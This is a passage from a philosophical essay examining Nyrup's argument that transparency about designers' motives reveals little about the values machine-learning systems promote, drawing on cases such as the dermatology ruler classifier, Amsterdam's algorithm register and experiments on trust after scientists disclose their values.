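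Three members of that team and two other colleagues discussed the problem again in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues 2018), a letter to a dermatology journal. They wrote that the algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". In *AI and the ruler*, the blogger Alex (2023) started from a retelling in which the ruler was the single most influential feature the model used, and traced the story back to the letter, which is much more cautious. Nyrup also presents the case as a real-world application, although Novoa's study was a proof of concept on existing images and doctors were not yet using the classifier on patients.

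The classifier's error looks more like a spurious correlation than specification gaming. A spurious correlation holds in the training data but not where people want to use the model. The classifier's designers had asked for the right thing, a correct diagnosis, but their photographs contained an accidental pattern. On photographs without that pattern, the classifier would do worse even by their own measure, whereas the game-playing agent would go on scoring well by its designers' measure for as long as the bug remained. Krakovna's collection *Specification gaming examples in AI* reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", though it describes the category as somewhat vague.

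Nyrup's argument doesn't depend on the distinction, because in both cases the designers failed to consider a possibility, and an account of their choices would have left it out. The distinction matters more for what people do next. Testing a classifier on photographs from other clinics may expose a spurious correlation, but more testing by the same score will never expose a loophole in that score. The ruler is also an easy case for explainable AI, because a heatmap that highlighted a ruler would alarm any dermatologist. Similar accidents may be less obvious. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a model that rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when the skin beside them had markings on it.

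Nyrup is more concerned about subtler cases, in which a system follows one plausible reading of its designers' goal. Suppose a hospital uses a model to identify the patients with the greatest needs, and frequent emergency visits turn out to be the best predictor. The model might then favour people in repeated crises over people whose kidneys are slowly failing. Many doctors would defend that selection, so there is no obvious failure to prompt an investigation.

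### How much the definition decides

A critic could object that Nyrup's conclusion follows too easily from his definitions. He defines value-ladenness by impact and retrospective transparency by motives and influences, so this kind of transparency tells people little about value-ladenness. Someone who defined value-ladenness by motives could argue just as easily that impact assessments miss the values.

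The definition settles what counts as success, but not how well motives predict impact. Nyrup says motives are indirect evidence of impact, and the quality of that evidence varies from case to case. A poor applicant can learn almost everything about the impact from a university's reasons for predicting price sensitivity, a Black patient can learn rather little from an insurer's reasons for predicting costs, and nobody can learn about a crash from a game designer's reasons. No definition could have produced this ordering, because it depends on what designers are in a position to know.

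The objection does show that Nyrup's standard leaves something out, because people sometimes have good reason to care about motives for their own sake. Passi and Barocas point out that an employer could deliberately choose a target that stands in for race, which would be hard to prove if the target looked neutral. Another employer might choose the same target innocently, with the same effect on applicants. American law treats intentional discrimination differently from an unintended disparity, and people could tell the two apart only if they had information about the employer's reasons.

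### What later testing can recover

One might also reply that the limits of transparency only delay disclosure, since the surprises in these examples were eventually discovered. Researchers found the bias in the cost label, and dermatologists noticed the rulers. Nyrup expects that once someone detects an effect, people will often be able to trace it to particular design decisions. Designers can then disclose it, and if they release the next version unchanged, the effect becomes part of what they knowingly chose.

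This is largely right about any particular effect, and Nyrup himself calls for more careful testing. But a delay can be harmful. Health systems were using the cost-based algorithm on patients before Obermeyer and colleagues examined it, and their study depended on unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions, objective and eventual outcomes. Most outside researchers have much less access. Testers also have to decide what to compare. Obermeyer and colleagues looked for differences by race, so they could have missed, for example, a disadvantage to people who live far from a hospital in the same data.

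Nyrup also replies that effects that are subtle or arise through complicated chains of causes may be hard to recognise at all. The evidence for this is necessarily thin, because every documented surprise is one that somebody noticed, so we can't infer from the known cases how many others there are. Nyrup claims only that such effects *could* escape detection. This is enough to show that prospective transparency isn't guaranteed to reveal them, but not that it usually fails to.

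## Whether disclosure makes value choices legitimate or trusted

Suppose the bank overcomes these difficulties and finds every effect of its lending model. It tells applicants, in words they understand, that the model rejects two reliable borrowers for every default it prevents, and that many of the people it rejects are parents returning to work. One of those parents would then know exactly which values the model promotes, but she could still ask why the bank's priorities should decide whether she gets a loan.

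Nyrup's paper does not address her question. His claim is that no kind of transparency reliably tells people which values a system promotes. A stronger claim is that disclosure, even if complete, does not make those values legitimate. One can argue for it as follows:

1. A decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it have reason to accept it.
2. They have such a reason only if they had a say in the decision, can contest it, or find its values acceptable.
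3. Disclosure alone provides none of these.
4. So disclosure alone does not make a decision legitimate.

The second premise is not in Nyrup's paper. He comes closest when he notes that value transparency can help the public take part in decisions, but there he treats disclosure as an aid to other measures and doesn't argue that legitimacy requires those measures.

Someone could reject the second premise by appealing to consent. A customer who understands a bank's terms and could easily borrow elsewhere has arguably accepted those terms by staying. This argument is plausible where people have real alternatives, but a person who is refused a benefit by the state cannot apply to a different state.

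### Democratic values

In *Democratic Values*, Schroeder defends one version of the added premise, starting from a case in which researchers did disclose their choices. In 1996 the Global Burden of Disease Study reported that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11% of the world's disease burden. The study discounted future losses, so that a year of health lost decades from now counted for less than one lost today. (At a rate of 3%, a year lost 30 years from now counts as 0.41 of a year.) It also gave extra weight to the middle years of life. Both choices favour conditions such as depression, which disable adults soon after onset, over those that kill small children. Without these two choices, the psychiatric share falls from 10.5% to 5.6%.

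The researchers acknowledged that these were value judgements and published an analysis of their effects, but they did not qualify their headline. Schroeder believes that nobody else had pointed out the problem in the two decades since. He has counted more than ten value choices that made a real difference to the study's results, and thinks a non-expert could hardly work out how they interact. He writes that when people can't trace the effect of a value, "transparency doesn't amount to much more than a warning".

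His second complaint is that even when those who rely on a scientist's results can trace the values behind them, those values may be "alien" to them. He therefore proposes that scientists base their main results on democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives, and put analyses based on other values in an appendix. Scientists could learn the public's values from opinion surveys or citizens' panels, then remove illegitimate ones, such as racist values, and correct those that rest on factual mistakes. A citizen who disagrees with the outcome would still have some reason to accept it, because her values counted in the process, as they do in an election that her party loses.

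Schroeder admits that this works better for public decisions than for private ones. He imagines Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health. If a study based on democratic values finds a pesticide safe, she should accept that the government may permit it, but she can reasonably refuse to use it in her own garden. The most serious complaint comes from people whom the majority repeatedly outvotes, often members of marginalised groups. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder considers the opposite problem of a scientist who consults the public and finds its values morally unacceptable.

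His proposal is about trust in science, with legitimacy as a way to earn that trust. It would apply fairly easily to a public health service, which could ask citizens whether to give extra care to the sickest patients or to those likely to cost the most. A private bank has no obvious electorate to ask. A vote also would not remove the problem that concerns Nyrup, because citizens who voted to help the sickest would not learn from the vote that a model trained on costs passes over many of those patients.

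### What Amsterdam disclosed about its algorithm

In *Transparency for AI systems* (2024), the philosopher Stefan Buijsman asks what an organisation must tell the public to show that its use of an algorithm is legitimate. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy comes from consent, good outcomes or a fair procedure. Buijsman doesn't choose between these views, and concludes that people need information about both outcomes and procedure. This information must cover the whole decision process, including the officials who act on the algorithm's output.

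Nyrup treats procedure separately because of a long line of psychological research showing that people tend to be more satisfied with a decision when they regard the process as fair, even if the decision goes against them. They care about "voice", the chance to be heard, and "benevolence", the decision makers' willingness to consider their needs.

Buijsman's main example of inadequate disclosure is an entry in Amsterdam's public register of algorithms, as it stood in April 2024. It describes a system that estimates the risk that someone is illegally renting out a home to tourists. The city explains that the system uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and that it looked into how many layers the trees needed to avoid overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training data. Staff can see which features raised or lowered a score. The city planned further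 research into bias during the pilot and trains employees not to trust the algorithm too much.

The entry leaves out how well any of these precautions worked. As Buijsman points out, the same description would fit a model with 60% accuracy or one with 99%. A promise to check for fairness is similarly uninformative unless the city chooses a measure, because the available measures conflict. Buijsman cites a simulation by Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018) in which an algorithm gave loans equally often to two groups. The poorer group received more loans that its members couldn't repay, and the resulting defaults widened the gap in wealth.

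In Nyrup's terms, the entry is mostly retrospective. Buijsman does not cite him but similarly concludes that knowing what developers did and intended is not enough to predict what their system will do. His remedy extends model cards and the design publicity framework of Loi and colleagues, which he thinks pay too little attention to the people and procedures around the algorithm. He illustrates the remedy's five parts with a fraud detection system.

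| What the organisation discloses | Example for fraud detection |
|---|---|
| The values it considered | Preventing fraud, fairness, people's ability to contest a decision |
| What it takes each value to mean | Fairness means that false accusations fall equally on different groups |
| How it measures each value | False positive rates, both for the algorithm and for officials' final decisions |
| How well the system performs | The scores, and whether they stay stable over time |
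| Conflicts between values | How it weighed catching more fraud against accusing more innocent people |

This is much better than the Amsterdam entry because the fourth part is prospective and would expose a model with 60% accuracy. Buijsman goes further, believing that it can give the public "all the information that is needed" to determine whether a procedure is legitimate.

That is too strong, because the hospital with the cost-based algorithm could have completed all five parts truthfully. If it had defined fairness as predicting costs equally well for Black and white patients, it would have published excellent scores without revealing the gap in health. In reply to a related worry, Buijsman says that journalists and auditors could notice when an organisation has left out an important value. An auditor who knew the research on health spending might also have questioned this measure. But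 when a system satisfies its specification in a way nobody foresaw, there may be no such expert, and the organisation can't publish a score for an effect it never thought to measure.

Letting people contest decisions can help, because their complaints give the designers information they lacked. This works only for people who know that something has gone wrong. A homeowner falsely accused by the city of letting to tourists will probably object, but a patient the hospital never invites to a programme may not know it exists.

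Buijsman's proposal also shows why disclosure is different from legitimacy. On his account, transparency helps people judge whether a procedure is legitimate, but it cannot make up for a procedure that ignores them. For example, a city could truthfully report that residents contested 500 decisions and that officials refused to reconsider any of them. The city would be transparent about contestability, but residents would still have good reason to reject the system.

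Pamuk likewise wants explanations of algorithms to serve public scrutiny.

### Nyrup on who controls the explanations

Nyrup has moved closer to the added premise in later public statements. The summary of his 2023 essay only restates the paper's message that transparency is not enough, but he goes further in DFF's *Rune Nyrup*, a profile by the Danish fund that pays for his current project. There he warns that AI-generated explanations can create a false sense of understanding, which others can exploit to mislead or manipulate. He also thinks it important that people affected by decisions have "a real opportunity to understand and potentially challenge" them.

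In *Power and algorithms*, an Aarhus University interview, Nyrup makes a more political argument. He describes an unequal relationship between users and the people who control the technology and choose what to highlight. He calls this problematic whatever their intentions. For example, a shop may explain that it recommended a product because similar customers bought it, but leave out that it designed the algorithm to increase sales. Nyrup hopes to spread this power more evenly, partly through explanations that users control.

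One of his examples is Google's image model Gemini. Its developers had programmed it to promote ethnic diversity, and it then produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers from 1943. Nyrup concludes that the people behind such systems make value judgements about what proper diversity is. The case also shows the limits of retrospective transparency, since a truthful notice about the developers' aim would hardly have led anyone to expect such pictures.

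His research group now studies "what counts as a democratic and legitimate distribution of power". It would be wrong to read an answer to this newer question into the 2022 paper. He still named opacity as his greatest concern in *Philosopher on AI*, an Omnibus interview from the turn of 2026.

### Does the paper call for transparency?

The preprint *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* classifies proposals for separating legitimate from illegitimate influences of values on machine learning. "Axiological" proposals declare a particular value legitimate or illegitimate. "Consequentialist" proposals judge values by their results, which engineers often equate with model performance. The preprint places Nyrup's paper in the axiological group, among works that each call for a single value, such as fairness, transparency or accountability.

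This classification fits the paper poorly. Nyrup treats transparency as a strategy for managing the effects of values, and spends most of the paper on where the strategy fails. He assumes that people benefit from knowing what a system may do to things they care about, which gives the classification some basis. But he never proposes a test for which values may influence a design, and nothing in the paper implies that a developer's racist aim would become acceptable if the developer disclosed it.

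The classification also obscures an agreement between the preprint and Nyrup. Under the heading "contextual adequacy", the preprint proposes judging an account of legitimate values by whether it leads to systems that suit a particular purpose, given particular users and background conditions. For instance, equal outcomes for different groups may be a poor aim in medical diagnosis, because some diseases are more common in some groups. Nyrup similarly concludes that the merits of transparency "cannot be evaluated in the abstract".

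### Experiments on trust

Advocates often hope that disclosure will at least make people trust experts more. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested this with two online experiments in the United States. Participants saw the final slide of a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about BPA, a chemical in plastics that may harm health. Depending on the slide, Spence stated that economic growth should be a top national priority, stated that public health should be, or mentioned no values. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. Participants rated Spence on seven-point scales.

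In the first experiment, which 494 people completed, trust in Spence fell by 0.89 points when Spence stated economic growth as a priority and by 0.46 when the stated priority was public health. In the second, which had 482 participants, Spence recommended stronger or weaker regulation of BPA. Mentioning economic growth lowered trust by 1.05 points, while mentioning public health had no clear effect. Stating values did not significantly raise any subgroup's ratings in either experiment, even among people who shared Spence's priority. In the first experiment, participants who favoured public health trusted Spence 0.92 points less if Spence stated the same priority and then found BPA harmful. Elliott and colleagues suggest that people suspect bias when a scientist's conclusion matches their values.

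Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with a larger sample and found a smaller drop in trust. They showed the same slides to 988 Americans and used an established questionnaire about experts' trustworthiness. Stating values lowered the average rating by 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.28 to a rise of 0.04, compared with a drop of 0.52 when they analysed the 2017 ratings in the same way. They suggest that the pandemic may have accustomed the public to scientists who speak up for public health.

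Hicks and Lobato also found no benefit from shared values once they accounted for which value Spence had stated. Participants generally rated Spence about 0.6 points higher when Spence put public health first, whatever their own priority. In a sample that leans towards public health, this can look like a preference for shared values. Spence's conclusion affected ratings more than disclosure or agreement did. The average rating was 5.47 when Spence found harm and 4.48 when Spence found none. The sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and BPA is much less politically divisive than climate change, so the results may not hold for more heated disputes.

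The replication is the better evidence because it had twice as many participants and did not split them into small subgroups. But both studies tested only the least informative kind of retrospective transparency, and the disclosure came from a scientist rather than an AI developer. Spence stated a general priority without explaining how it had affected the research or how relying on the conclusion might affect anyone.

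*Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025) examines a case closer to machine learning. American adults read a first-person story in which a medical scientist explained the values behind their work on AI for diagnosis. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent became more absorbed in the story and identified more with the scientist. Those who identified more were more likely to hold beliefs that matched the story, and these beliefs were associated with a greater intention to communicate further. The study recommends that scientists talk about altruistic motives rather than their credentials or ambitions. This may help them persuade people, but a developer with admirable motives can still build a diagnostic model that fails some patients.

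According to Buijsman, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had participants use an algorithm to divide goods within a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, although many participants understood the explanation. Perceived fairness did rise when participants could try other divisions, discuss them and depart from the algorithm's recommendation, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Buijsman thinks participants valued having a voice, but acknowledges that they may have just discovered that no better division was available.

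This fits the view that people want more than information, but it does not prove the added premise, because perceived fairness and trustworthiness are not the same as legitimacy. If a bank's appeals process reassured applicants but never changed a decision, their approval would rest on a mistake.

### When trust has good grounds

Intemann therefore asks whether transparency promotes *warranted* trust. Trust in an expert is warranted when there are good reasons to think her trustworthy, which requires competence, reliable methods, honesty, and good will towards the people her work affects. Disclosing values can provide evidence of all four. A scientist who does so admits where her expertise ends, opens her assumptions to criticism, avoids concealment, and may show that she cares about the public or at least respects those who disagree.

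Intemann accepts that disclosure is not enough to secure warranted trust, but argues that critics have not shown that concealing values would do better. This is a reasonable defence of honesty in the bank's case too. If applicants lose confidence because they learn that the model rejects reliable borrowers, their distrust is justified, and it would be misleading to count it as a drawback of transparency in a trust survey.

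Metzen adds accountability to the demands for mere transparency and publicity. Accountability would require the bank to respond when applicants criticise its choice of penalty. Only this demand comes close to giving them a way to contest that choice, and it goes beyond transparency as Nyrup defines it, which does not oblige anyone to answer criticism.

Each demand can backfire. An unexplained disclosure may make sound work look biased. Metzen also cites research suggesting that advisers who have declared a conflict of interest sometimes feel freer to give biased advice, since they have warned their audience. Publicity takes experts' time and the public's attention, and Nguyen warns that it can lead experts to distort their explanations. Accountability exposes experts to unfair criticism as well as fair. After someone leaked climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia, sceptics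 accused the scientists of fraud, which damaged public trust. Hostile campaigns can also frighten researchers into avoiding a topic or understating their findings.
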